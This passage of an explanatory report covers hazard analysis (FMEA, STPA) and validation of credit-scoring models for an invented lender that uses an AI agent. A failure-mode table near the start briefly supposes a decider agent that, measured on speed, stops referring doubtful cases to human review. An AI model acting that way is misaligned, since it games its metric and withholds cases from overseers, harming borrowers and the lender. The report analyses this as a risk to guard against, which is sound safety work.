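| Communication failure | Agents understand a message differently | The reader marks an account "verified" because the number is legible, and the payer takes this to mean that the owner is genuine |
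| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models share a blind spot | The decider and the reviewer both miss the same forgery |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors | The reviewer agrees with a confident but wrong decision |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent works from wrong assumptions about what another knows | The reader leaves out a missing page because it treats the decider as having seen the file |
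| Mixed motives | Agents pursue targets that conflict | The decider, measured on speed, stops referring doubtful cases |

Reid and colleagues drew these failure modes from earlier research and illustrated them with invented businesses. In one, a forecasting agent misreads sales of 10,500 units as 105,000, and other agents then order materials, reschedule the factory and book trucks to match. The researchers did not test such a system, and they do not present the list as complete. They leave severity to each organisation to judge because it depends on the use. The lender can take ideas for rows from the list, but it has to work out the scores itself.

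### Where it stops working

A broken temperature sensor is often easy to notice because it sends no signal or an impossible reading, but an agent's false summary of a bank statement looks just like a correct one. Reading the summary more carefully does not help much, so the team should give such failures a high detection score unless a check uses another source, such as a record obtained directly from the applicant's bank.

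*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a framework called FAME for this kind of failure in cars. A separate monitor enforces explicit limits on what the AI component may do and puts the system into a safe state when it detects a failure. The lender could similarly hold any application in which the stated income exceeds the deposits. But this works only if someone can specify the limit. No simple rule distinguishes a financially sound florist from a weak one, so a monitor would not catch the scoring model's mistake.

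The cause column is difficult too. The team can write "blurred scan" next to the misread income, but it may not know why the agent read an equally blurred scan correctly. Pitale and colleagues argue that FMEA relies on a traceable chain from cause to effect, which a model with millions of interacting parameters lacks. One researcher told Rismani and colleagues that the functions of a large model have no clear boundaries inside it, so an analyst cannot divide it into parts like a bicycle.

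Sometimes the team cannot tell whether a component has failed. Suppose the agent approves a business with no income in January. This is sensible for an ice-cream seller but probably a mistake for a bakery, so a row listing "approves businesses with no recent income" as a failure would be wrong for the ice-cream seller. Some hazards arise without any component failing, and others require several failures at once. The lender will need other methods to find the first kind and to calculate the chance of the second.

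The occurrence score has the weakest support. A carmaker can look up how often a part has failed, and slides by AIAG and VDA (2019) include an occurrence scale measured in incidents per thousand vehicles. The lender has no such record for a new agent. Touzet and colleagues count the lack of historical data among the main sources of uncertainty about advanced AI. A practitioner interviewed by Rismani and colleagues said "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

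A short pilot would not establish how often the agent changes the payee on a loan. If the lender ran the agent on 20 loans a day for 30 days, and the agent changed the payee on one loan in a thousand, the lender would more likely than not see no case among the 600 loans. At full volume, the same rate would mean six such loans a month. If the supplier then updated the language model, the lender would have to test again, because the old results might no longer apply. Until the lender has a longer record, it should enter a range in the occurrence column and check whether the ranking changes between the low and high ends.

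### What the studies tested

Researchers have tested FMEA on AI systems much less than they have recommended it. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning as part of their work. The interviewer explained FMEA in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example, and then discussed it with them for ten. Participants liked its ordered steps, and some said it resembled exercises they already did. They doubted that they could list every failure mode, and they wanted more attention to the setting in which people would use a system. None of them carried out an FMEA during the study, and they had no expertise in safety engineering. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners would find the method useful, but they can't show whether it finds failures that other methods miss.

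Pitale and colleagues filled in a table for a reference design they assembled from two published driving models, using expert judgment to score eight failure modes. The two highest-scoring failures were detecting obstacles that weren't there and mispredicting how other road users would move. Each had a severity of 9, an occurrence of 7 and a detection score of 4, for a risk priority number (RPN) of 252. After the researchers added safeguards to the design and scored it again, both RPNs fell to 63.

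The whole improvement came from the detection scores, which the researchers set to 1, the best possible score, for all eight failure modes. They left severity and occurrence unchanged, even for remedies such as cleaning the training data, which one would expect to make errors rarer rather than easier to detect. They did not build the new design or measure how many errors its safeguards caught, so the fall to 63 is a prediction. The choice of ranking also matters. By Barsalou's matrix, all eight failure modes start with a High action priority, and four of them, including the top two, remain High after the safeguards.

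Their method also requires access to the model's internal structure, which a lender that rents its language model from a supplier would usually lack. But the lender could still measure detection by planting 100 misread incomes in test applications and counting how many the consistency check and the second language model stop. If they stopped 70, the team could base its detection score on a measured rate of 70%, at least for errors like the ones it planted.

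## Finding harmful decisions when no component has failed

FMEA starts from a failed component, so it can miss losses caused by interactions between working parts, as when anti-theft devices disabled rental cars on a ferry. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts instead start by asking which decisions would cause harm, in what circumstances, and why a person or program would make them.

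Leveson and Thomas illustrate the problem with NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected a landing. The sensors also gave false signals while the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but it was missing from the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, so the spacecraft crashed even though every part worked as designed.

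In STPA, a controller is any person, team or program that makes decisions about something else. It gives commands, known as control actions, and receives feedback about their effects. It also has a process model, its picture of whatever it controls, which Thomas (2024) describes as the controller's beliefs in slides introducing the method. The lander's software had a very simple process model, in which the spacecraft was either in the air or on the ground. The false signals made that model wrong, so while the spacecraft was still in the air, the software gave a command that would have been correct on the ground.

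### The lender's control structure

STPA has four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out the loss scenarios that could produce them. They then write requirements to prevent those scenarios.

Three losses are enough to illustrate the method on the lender. The lender may lose money it has lent, a business may take on debt it cannot repay, and a sound business may go without a loan it qualified for. Two hazards can lead to these losses: unsupported loans, which go to businesses whose current finances cannot support the repayments, and stranded applicants, which are sound businesses short of funds because the lender has refused them or kept them waiting.

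In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, with those who have the most authority at the top. The table describes the lender's structure in words.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Risk team | Set the acceptable losses | Quarterly report on losses |
| Risk team | Loan officer and agent | Set the approval threshold; suspend the agent | Monthly figures on approvals, referrals and missed repayments |
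| Loan officer | Payments on referred cases | Approve; refuse | The applicant's documents and the agent's summary |
| Agent | Payments on all other cases | Approve; refuse; refer | Documents, bank data, default probability, results of the two checks |
| Payment connection | The lender's money | Pay | Confirmation from the receiving bank |

The applicants are at the bottom, outside the system boundary. The lender cannot control them, but it depends on them for documents and later for repayments.

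Drawing the structure can itself reveal a problem. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a USENIX article, uses four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the system, and a way to observe the system's state. The agent has a goal and can act, but it never observes whether its borrowers repay. Only the risk team receives that information, months after the decision.

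### When an approval is unsafe

In the third step, the analysts ask when each control action would lead to a hazard. The table applies the four types of unsafe control action to the agent's action "approve".

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not approve a sound florist that needs stock for the spring | Stranded applicant |
| Given when unsafe | The agent approves a business whose income has just collapsed | Unsupported loan |
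| Too early or too late | The agent approves before the second language model has finished its review | Unsupported loan |
| | The agent approves a sound florist after the spring season has ended | Stranded applicant |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The approval expires before the owner has had time to sign | Stranded applicant |
| | The approval stays open for two months while the business declines | Unsupported loan |

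After an approval, the lender's offer stays open until the owner signs, and the business can change in the meantime. A team that just listed its worries could easily overlook this, because the approval itself takes only a moment.

Rismani and colleagues explain that a full description of an unsafe control action names the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because "the agent approves a loan" usually describes what the lender wants. It describes an unsafe action only when the analyst adds a context such as "to a business whose income has just collapsed".

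The lender's structure contains nine control actions, so the analysts have 36 questions to answer. Some of the most important questions are about what people do. For instance, if the risk team waits a week after the first signs of fraud to suspend the agent, the agent may lend another $28 million in the meantime.

### From an old bank record to a bad loan

Reversing an unsafe control action gives a rule, such as "the agent must not approve a business whose income has just collapsed". To enforce the rule, the lender has to know how the agent could come to break it. The Google engineers in the USENIX article group the possible scenarios into four kinds, which look like this at the lender:

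- The controller behaves wrongly. The agent has a current bank record but overlooks the fall in income.
- The controller receives wrong feedback, or none. The agent's bank record is out of date.
- The command does not arrive. The agent withdraws an approval, but the withdrawal never reaches the payment connection.
- The controlled system behaves wrongly. The payment connection pays a loan that the agent refused.

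Suppose the lender has bought a feed that fetches applicants' transactions directly from their banks, to guard against forged and misread statements. The supplier designed the feed to return its latest copy whenever a bank does not respond, so that applicants need not wait. On 20 April one bank changes its login procedure, and the feed can no longer connect. On 1 May a bakery with an account at this bank loses the supermarket contract that brought in most of its income. On 15 May the bakery applies for a loan, and the feed returns an out-of-date record from before it lost the contract.

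The lender makes an unsupported loan even though every component works as designed. The agent receives a genuine record that is 25 days old and reads it correctly. The scoring model correctly calculates a low probability of default from those figures. The consistency check finds that the record matches the bakery's April statement. The second language model reviews the decision against the same record and finds nothing wrong. The owner answers every question on the form truthfully, but no question covers lost contracts. The payment connection sends $20,000 to the right account.

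Nobody at the lender learns of the mistake for four months, because the first repayment is due after three months and the lender waits another 30 days before recording a missed payment. If 5% of approved businesses use this bank, the agent lends $24 million to about 1,200 of them on the basis of old records during those four months. If 2% of those businesses have had a similar collapse in income, the lender has made 24 loans, worth $480,000, that the borrowers' current income doesn't support.

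Even the repayment figures might not reveal the cause, because 24 bad loans among the 24,000 made in those months would barely change the default rate. Someone checking the dates of the records would see within a week that all of this bank's approvals, about ten a day, relied on data from 20 April.

The scenario leads to four requirements.

| Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The feed supplies the date of every bank record | To tell old records from current ones |
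| The payment connection holds any approval that rests on a record more than three days old | To stop the unsupported loan |
| The risk team receives a daily count of held approvals for each bank | To reveal a broken connection |
| The lender checks the account balances of a sample of borrowers a month after payment, with their permission | To get feedback before the first repayment is due |

New requirements can cause new problems, so the analysts have to examine them too. If the held approvals go to the loan officer, a broken connection to this bank gives her ten more cases a day. If she cannot keep up, the lender stops some unsupported loans but leaves sound applicants waiting.

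Google had a similar accident in 2021, which the engineers describe in the USENIX article. One of its programs reduces the computing capacity reserved for a service if the service consistently uses less than its share. The program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low and, as designed, calculated a smaller share. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could step in, but it notified nobody. When the change took effect, it caused a significant outage. The lender's hold on old records could also go unnoticed without the daily count.

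### The same example in an FMEA

An FMEA team could also have found the old bank record. "Returns an old record" is a common failure mode of a data feed, and the team could have given it a row and three scores. But the supplier had designed the feed to return old copies, so a team looking for faults might not have counted this as one. The late repayment figures are harder to find with FMEA because the feedback the lender lacks is not a component that can fail.

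| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The data feed | The agent's approval |
| Question | How can the feed fail? | When would an approval do harm, and why would the agent give it? |
| Old bank record | A row, if the team regards it as a failure | A scenario, whether or not anyone regards it as a failure |
| Late repayment figures | No row | Missing feedback |
| Misspelt address | A row with an RPN of 60 | Left out, because it leads to neither hazard |
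| Result | A ranked list of failures | Requirements linked to hazards, without a ranking |

FMEA can identify failures that make a system unsafe as well as unreliable. The lender's FMEA table included runaway payments, which would put the company out of business. Slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) understate what FMEA covers. They assign it to failures that make a system unreliable but not unsafe, and assign STPA to scenarios that are unsafe whether or not anything fails.

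Claims that STPA is better come mostly from people who developed it or chose to use it. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, and took less time and money. They give no figures there and refer readers to presentations at MIT's workshops on the method. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) chose STPA over FMEA for an AI agent that writes software, reasoning that FMEA is weaker on risks that arise between components. They did not base this judgment on trying both methods.

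The methods work best together for the lender. STPA suits the decisions that the agent and the staff make, and FMEA suits the feeds, file formats and payment software around them. The lender can also use the FMEA scores to help decide what to fix first.

### Studies of AI systems

Few published studies apply STPA to AI. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues tried it on three systems and used the experience to write a guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

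| System | Type of model | Who acts on the output | Some of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Linear regression, a simple statistical model | A doctor | Death or injury; the doctor's reputation; privacy |
| Insulin dosing for people with diabetes | Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards | An insulin pump, without a person | Death or injury; quality of life; money |
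| Image generation for video storyboards | Generative models that turn text into pictures | An artist | Creativity; diversity; quality |

Rismani did each analysis and checked the hazards against published research and with experts. Her co-authors reviewed the results. The four steps still applied, but each needed some adaptation.

In the first step, the researchers counted social harms as losses alongside injuries and poor performance. They also drew the system boundary around the work of building and using a model instead of around the model itself. Developers can choose the data and the design, but they can only partly see what an opaque model learns and have little control over it. For the lender, the system would include the people who choose the agent's supplier, write its instructions and accept its updates.

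In the second step, the researchers allowed a component to change roles. The sepsis warning normally advises a doctor, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow it, the warning system is effectively in control. The lender's officer could end up in the same position as those doctors if her manager asked her to justify every disagreement with the agent's summary.

The third step needed the least change. The four types of unsafe control action still applied, although whether an action was harmful often depended more on its social setting than on its exact timing. In the fourth step, the researchers added scenarios in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a model can do before anyone adapts the safeguards. For example, the lender's supplier might update a language model without notice.

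Rismani and colleagues claim that PHASE helps analysts find hazards in the system as a whole, take account of social causes, trace a harm to the people who can prevent it, and keep the analysis current as the system changes. The sepsis case supports the first claim well. An auditor who checked only the warning model could find its accuracy acceptable, yet a baby could still die because a doctor trusted a wrong warning or misread a correct one.

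The other benefits have less support. The researchers inferred them from their own analyses, without running a second method on the same systems or following those systems to see which harms occurred. None of the three cases involves an agent, and none is economic, although "loss of money" appears in the insulin analysis. A doctor and a patient usually want the same result, but the lender and a refused business do not, so PHASE has not yet been tried on the conflicts that are normal in lending.

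*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) comes closer to economic decisions. It adapts STPA to ethics, gives "loss of fairness" as an example of a loss, and replaces unsafe control actions with "unethical AI actions". It also draws on a 2022 proposal by Sharifi and colleagues for certifying financial technology. If the lender's analysts listed unfairness as a loss, they could write "the agent refuses a sound florist because few florists appear in the repayment records" and look for its causes, such as the missing repayment data from refused businesses.

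But Zhou and Chen do not apply STPA to a case of unfairness. Their tables of losses, hazards and unsafe actions all concern transparency. Some entries also repeat each other without showing how harm comes about. For example, one loss is the loss of documentation about the data, and the matching hazard is that nobody obtained this documentation. Their case study of a system that shortlists job applicants explains how suppliers answer questions about bias and how validators review the answers, but it does not report any bias that the process uncovered.

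### Trials at Google

The most detailed industrial evidence comes from Google, whose engineers use STPA to prevent outages. *STPA for Software Systems*, USENIX's description of a talk about this work, attributes most unforeseen outages to complex interactions, even when everything works to specification.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports an early trial in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a Google system. Doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. In the later USENIX article, Google's engineers say that they have found hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems, and that each analysis took weeks of an engineer's work.

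These results are encouraging, but Google evaluated its own programme, and Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, also co-wrote the account of the early trial. The claim that four incidents were prevented is a judgment about what would otherwise have happened. The hundreds of scenarios vary widely in importance, and the reports don't show what the same engineers would have found with another method. The reports also concern outages, which are much easier to recognise than an unfair refusal.

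Google has found STPA hard to teach. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, writes that a typical control structure there has only 10 to 15 boxes, but that people need time and expert guidance to choose the right level of detail. About half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop attended, and most participants did not go on to analyse their own systems. According to the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the company is now adapting STPA to make it more practical for commercial software. Holthaus also reports that Google's developers design the control path with care but spend little time, if any, on the feedback path. His team often finds missing or inadequate feedback when it introduces STPA to a new group.

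Mylius recommends that AI companies without a structured method begin with a pilot. One or two people would analyse a single threat, using information from colleagues who know the system well. They would compare their scenarios with the hazards the company already knew about, and record how much work it took. The lender could do this for unsupported loans, comparing the scenarios with its FMEA table. If two analysts spent a month on it and found only the old bank record, the lender could weigh that work against a possible $480,000.

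### Objections and replies

STPA does not estimate probabilities. An analyst can use it to show how an old record leads to an unsupported loan, but not how often this will happen, so a lender with a long list of scenarios is left unsure where to spend its money. Mylius replies that expert judgment may be the best available method where data are sparse, and that statistics are a poor guide to unprecedented events. He adds that analysts can concentrate on the unsafe control actions that lead to the worst losses. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because they had no data on how often such events occur, and numbers would have given a false impression of precision.

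This reply works better for advanced AI in general than for a lender. The lender can count how often a bank connection fails and how long each failure lasts, even though nobody can look up how often a new agent will misjudge a bakery. The lender should use STPA to find the scenarios, collect data on their parts where it can, and calculate how likely the scenarios are with other methods, such as fault trees.

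The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts with the same information would draw different control structures and find different hazards. An analyst who considered the bank feed the supplier's responsibility might leave it out and miss the bakery case. They respond that STPA records such judgments so that others can check them. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. The lender could give the same system to two teams and count the scenarios that only one of them found, which would at least show how much the results vary between teams.

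Analysts also cannot prove that they have found everything. The list of 36 questions helps, because a reviewer can see which ones the team has not answered. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a similar formal structure for loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. But these checks cover only what is in the control structure. If the analysts forget that a broker fills in some of the applications, none of the 36 questions will cover the broker.

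The control structure can also oversimplify relationships. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that STPA reduces them all to control and feedback, so it captures cooperation and social influence poorly. At the lender, an arrow labelled "review" would not show that the second language model tends to agree with a confident agent, so the analysts would have to look for that tendency themselves.

STPA is especially hard to apply to language models because it requires a description of the controller's beliefs. For the Mars lander, this was a single belief about whether it was on the ground. Nobody can write down all the beliefs that an agent's language model has about a bakery, and the agent's explanation of its decision may be inaccurate.

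Carlucci and colleagues found that STPA needed little adaptation for their software-writing agent, but they worked at a high level of abstraction and from public documents, so they did not have to describe the agent's beliefs in detail. The lender can avoid much of the difficulty of describing those beliefs by listing what its agent needs to know to approve a loan safely, such as the business's current income and the true owner of the account. For each item, the lender can ask where the information comes from, how old it is, and whether an ordinary program can check it before any money moves. The payment connection enforces the three-day limit on bank records in this way, whatever the agent has concluded. But the limit doesn't help if the agent misjudges the bakery from a current record. The lender has to test the agent to find out how often that happens.

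## Checking whether a scoring model's decisions are valid

The scoring model is easier to test than the agent, because the lender can wait and compare each predicted probability of default with what the business did. It needs answers to three questions:

- Does the model rank risky businesses above safe ones?
- Are its probabilities right?
- Does the quantity it predicts justify the decision?

A model can rank businesses well and give accurate probabilities, and still lead to decisions that nobody can justify.

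### Ranking and probabilities

Statisticians call a score's ability to separate defaulters from repayers "discrimination", which here does not mean unfair treatment. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen repayer. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose two businesses that later defaulted had predicted risks of 12% and 6%, and three that repaid had 8%, 4% and 3%. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a repayer. The defaulter has the higher predicted risk in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

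Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people who work in or around US lending. Some firms used the AUC, while others used plain accuracy, a forecast of dollars lost, or the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic. KS is the largest gap, over all possible thresholds, between the share of defaulters above the threshold and the share of repayers above it. In the example, the gap is largest at a threshold of 5%, with both defaulters but only a third of repayers above it, so KS is 0.67.

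The AUC and KS depend only on the order of the scores, so neither would show that a model had estimated every probability at half its true value.

A model is calibrated if events it gives a 4% probability happen about 4% of the time. Suppose the lender made 1,000 loans with a predicted default risk of 4%, and 80 borrowers defaulted instead of the expected 40. The 40 extra defaults could cost the lender up to $800,000, and it could not have foreseen this loss from the AUC.

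Errors in different groups can also cancel out. If 500 bakeries and 500 florists all have a predicted risk of 6%, and 45 bakeries and 15 florists default, the total of 60 defaults matches the prediction. But the predicted risk is twice the florists' actual default rate and two-thirds of the bakeries'.

Validators often summarise calibration by regressing the outcomes on the model's log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment). A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 are ideal. A slope below 1 means that the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), the slope for a recalibrated model stayed between 0.97 and 1.02 on simulated data, but ranged from 0.87 to 1.14 over ten splits of a real dataset on home-equity credit. This wider range shows that a single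 good calibration result may depend partly on the sample. A lender should not take the range as its own margin of error, because about half of the borrowers in the dataset defaulted, far more than in an ordinary loan book.

### Testing on later loans

Back-testing means comparing a model's past predictions with what happened afterwards. The test loans should come from a later period than the loans used to train and tune the model. *CredWise* (2026), for example, trained a credit model on loans from 2007 to 2016, tuned it on loans from 2017 and tested it on loans from 2018. Splitting the loans at random makes the test easier, because loans from the same months and the same economy appear in both the development and test data.

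Suppose the invented lender's model predicted 240 defaults among the 6,000 loans made in January, and 300 occurred. A bad winter hits many shops at once, so one bad month is weaker evidence against the model than it would be if defaults were independent. With independent defaults, the standard deviation would be √(6,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 15, and the gap of 60 would be four standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance.

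Drift is a change over time that makes old test results a poor guide to the present. Suppose restaurants default 10% of the time and other businesses 4%. If restaurants grow from 10% to 30% of borrowers, the overall default rate rises from 4.6% to 5.8%, but the model's predictions are still right because it already rates restaurants as riskier. If energy prices then rise, and restaurants with the same accounts as before start to default 15% of the time, the model's 10% prediction is too low. The lender can see the share of restaurants grow as applications arrive. It learns that restaurants have become riskier only from missed repayments, which it records four months after lending at the earliest.

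### The businesses the lender refused

All these tests use businesses that received a loan. Among the 6,000 approved in January, 300 defaulted, or 5%. Nobody knows how many of the 4,000 refused businesses would have defaulted, so the default rate for all 10,000 applicants could have been anywhere from 3%, if none of them would have, to 43%, if all of them would have.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes the selective labels problem, in which the outcome, or "label", is missing because of an earlier decision. The problem matters most when a lender wants to replace its model. If the new model would approve 500 businesses that the old one refused, the lender has no repayment records for those businesses.

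*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) says it is common but potentially invalid to train and test a model on an unrepresentative sample as if it represented everyone. It cites consumer lending research in which disparities between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants.

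Lenders have three main remedies, each with its own assumption.

| Remedy | What the lender does | Default rate for all 10,000 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject inference | Estimates the missing outcomes from approved businesses with similar records, and gets 600 defaults | 9% | Refused and approved businesses with the same records would repay equally often |
| Random approvals | Approves 200 of the 4,000 at random, and 40 default | About 9% to 13% | The 200 are a random sample, and those offered a loan take it |
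| Bounds | Assumes that refused businesses default at one to four times the approved rate | 5% to 11% | The true rate lies within those limits |

Reject inference fails if the refusals depended on something the lender did not record. Suppose the loan officer refused several cafés because their owners gave evasive answers on the telephone. In the lender's records these cafés look like the ones she approved, so the lender would infer that they were just as safe. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), the decisive test of a method is to try it on a sample in which the outcomes of both accepted and rejected applicants are known, but a lender with such a sample would have little need for reject inference.

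Coston and colleagues suggest handling unrecorded reasons by finding something that affects who gets a loan but has no effect on repayment. For example, if the lender assigned cases at random to a strict officer and a lenient one, the extra businesses that the lenient officer approved would show how borderline applicants perform.

Random approvals give the best evidence, but they are expensive. The 200 loans put $4 million at risk, and 40 defaults could cost $800,000. Some of these businesses would also take on debt they could not repay, one of the losses the assessment is meant to prevent. Smaller loans would reduce the damage but give weaker evidence, because a business that repays $2,000 might not be able to repay $20,000.

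Bounds take little work to compute and show the uncertainty in full. They can still settle a decision if both ends of the range lead to the same choice. If approving another 500 businesses would lose money even at the lowest plausible default rate, the lender can decide against it without a better estimate.

### Decisions that change outcomes and markets that move

Even complete records would describe only what happened under the lender's past decisions. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls predictions "performative" when they change the outcomes they predict. In its example, a bank charges a customer a high interest rate because its model predicts default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

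If the invented lender used the score to set its rates, a year's interest on a $20,000 loan might be $2,000 for a bakery with a low predicted risk and $5,000 for one with a high predicted risk. A bakery that could afford $3,000 would repay at the lower rate and default at the higher one, so either prediction would look correct in a back-test.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes the opposite effect, in which a lower predicted risk leads to cheaper loans, and people who used to look risky repay them. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) points out that refusing someone a loan can also change the outcome, because it may raise their chance of going bankrupt. A lender that treated later bankruptcies among the businesses it had refused as proof of good judgment could be counting some that it had caused.

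Predicting default at a stated interest rate could account for the effect of pricing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) considers it harder to account for customers who change their behaviour because they know about the model. For example, a shop owner might borrow from a relative to raise the shop's bank balance the week before applying. If many owners do this, a high balance no longer indicates a healthy business.

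A market can also change while a firm waits to learn whether its predictions were right. Zillow, a US property website, bought homes from their owners and resold them some months later, using models to forecast the resale prices. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had been much harder to forecast than the company had expected. Zillow had bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold only 3,032, so it was buying homes much faster than it could check its forecasts against actual sale prices.

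A buyer like Zillow faces a selection problem even in a calm market. Suppose its valuations are right on average, but half are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. For homes worth $300,000, it offers $315,000 to half of the owners and $285,000 to the rest. If only the owners with high offers sell, the buyer overpays by $15,000 on every home it buys, although its average error over all the homes is zero. Zillow's published losses do not show how much came from selection and how much from the market, but a test of valuations on all homes would have missed the selection effect.

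### Measuring the wrong thing

A measure has construct validity if it captures what the decision is about. The measure used in Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme, clearly did not. Robodebt used a simple averaging rule and no AI, but a statistical model can fail in the same way.

The benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost the job and lived on benefits with no other income for the remaining 13. Robodebt would assign them an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. Even if they had truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, the calculation would produce A$13,000 of apparently unreported income, and the government would demand benefits back.

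The tax figure and the arithmetic were correct. But an annual average equals fortnightly income only for people whose pay never varies, and people who claim benefits for part of a year are unlikely to have steady pay. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion, made against some 433,000 people.

To find such mismatches, Coston and colleagues suggest asking developers what they would ask an oracle that knew the future, then comparing that question with the outcome recorded in their data. The lender might ask whether a business could repay the loan without damaging itself, but its records show only whether a payment was more than 30 days late. They would count a bakery that sold its oven to meet the repayments as a success, and an ice-cream seller that paid in full when summer began, 40 days late, as a default.

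Developers also ask whether each input has a plausible connection to the outcome, and whether the people in the data resemble those the model will score. No model passes perfectly, if only because it uses past data to make decisions about the future, so the developers have to judge how large each mismatch is.

### The argument against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan go further in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making decisions about that individual based on the prediction. They make seven objections to it, which would apply to the lender as follows.

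| Objection | At the lender |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | The interest rate or the refusal itself affects whether the business survives |
| Developers can rarely measure what they care about | Late payments stand in for unaffordable debt |
| The training data differ from the cases the model will judge | Only approved businesses have repayment records |
| People's futures are hard to predict | A bakery may lose its main customer after the loan |
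| Technical fixes cannot remove unequal performance between groups | The model has seen few florists |
| People cannot properly contest a prediction | A refused florist cannot prove that she would have repaid |
| People adapt to the model | Shops inflate their balances before applying |

Developers usually justify these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues examined eight consequential applications and concluded that the objections applied to all eight and that redesign would not easily resolve them. They argue that the systems therefore fail by their developers' own standards, and that developers should have to show that using one is not harmful. Coston and colleagues conclude more narrowly that an organisation should ask whether a model is appropriate at all before it asks about fairness, and they criticise checklists written as if deployment were already decided.

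One could reply that human decisions fail the same tests. A loan officer, too, has seen repayments only from people who got loans, relies on rough signs of a sound business, and cannot foresee a lost contract. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) notes that many people saw loan officers' discretion as a possible source of discrimination long before algorithms took over lending decisions.

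This is a good argument against returning decisions to loan officers, but it does not show that the model is good enough. The lender has other options, such as published criteria or a small first loan that grows after repayment. A single model can also refuse every florist, whereas if ten loan officers each misjudge a different trade, a refused florist can try another officer. The lender could test the argument by having officers and the model judge the same applications, including some of the random approvals.

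The objections are also weaker for lending than for uses such as predicting crime. Whether a business repays is close to what the lender wants to know, and the lender finds out within months. Not knowing whether refused businesses would have repaid is still a serious problem, as is unequal performance between groups.

### Fairness measures that conflict

Suppose two groups of 1,000 businesses apply for loans. If the lender approved them all, 100 businesses in group A and 200 in group B would default. The scoring model puts each business in a band with a 5% or 30% risk of default, and the bands are accurate for both groups. The lender approves everyone in the 5% band.

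| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In the 5% band, approved | 800 | 400 |
| In the 30% band, refused | 200 | 600 |
| Default rate among approved businesses | 5% | 5% |
| Sound businesses refused | 140 of 900 (16%) | 420 of 800 (53%) |

The model is fair by one measure, calibration within groups, because a given score means the same risk in A and B. It does badly on the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the other's. The ratio here is 0.5, and under a common rule of thumb from US employment law, anything below 0.8 is a warning. A third measure, separation, requires equal error rates, so that sound businesses have the same chance of approval in both groups. The model fails this measure because a sound business in group B is more than three times as likely to be refused as one in group A.

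The lender can't satisfy all three measures with this model, because the groups differ in how often they default. It has to choose according to which loss matters most. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison by Kozodoi and colleagues that recommends separation for credit scoring, since wrongly approving and wrongly refusing an applicant have different costs. But to measure separation, the lender needs the outcomes of refused businesses, which are in the last row of the table. It never sees those outcomes, so it needs random approvals or one of the other remedies.

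Another approach is to change an applicant's race or sex in the data and see whether the score changes. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) explains that this can miss unfairness because the test leaves postcode, employment sector and education unchanged, and these also vary with race, sex or class. The paper instead compares people from different groups who have similar finances.

Coots and colleagues tested whether a lender's pricing was fair by comparing its returns on loans to different groups, which should be similar if the lender prices risk accurately. They examined 79,251 personal loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for other racial and ethnic groups. Loans to men returned 8.3%, compared with 9.1% for women. This suggests that the platform underpriced the risk of lending to Black and male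 borrowers and overcharged women.

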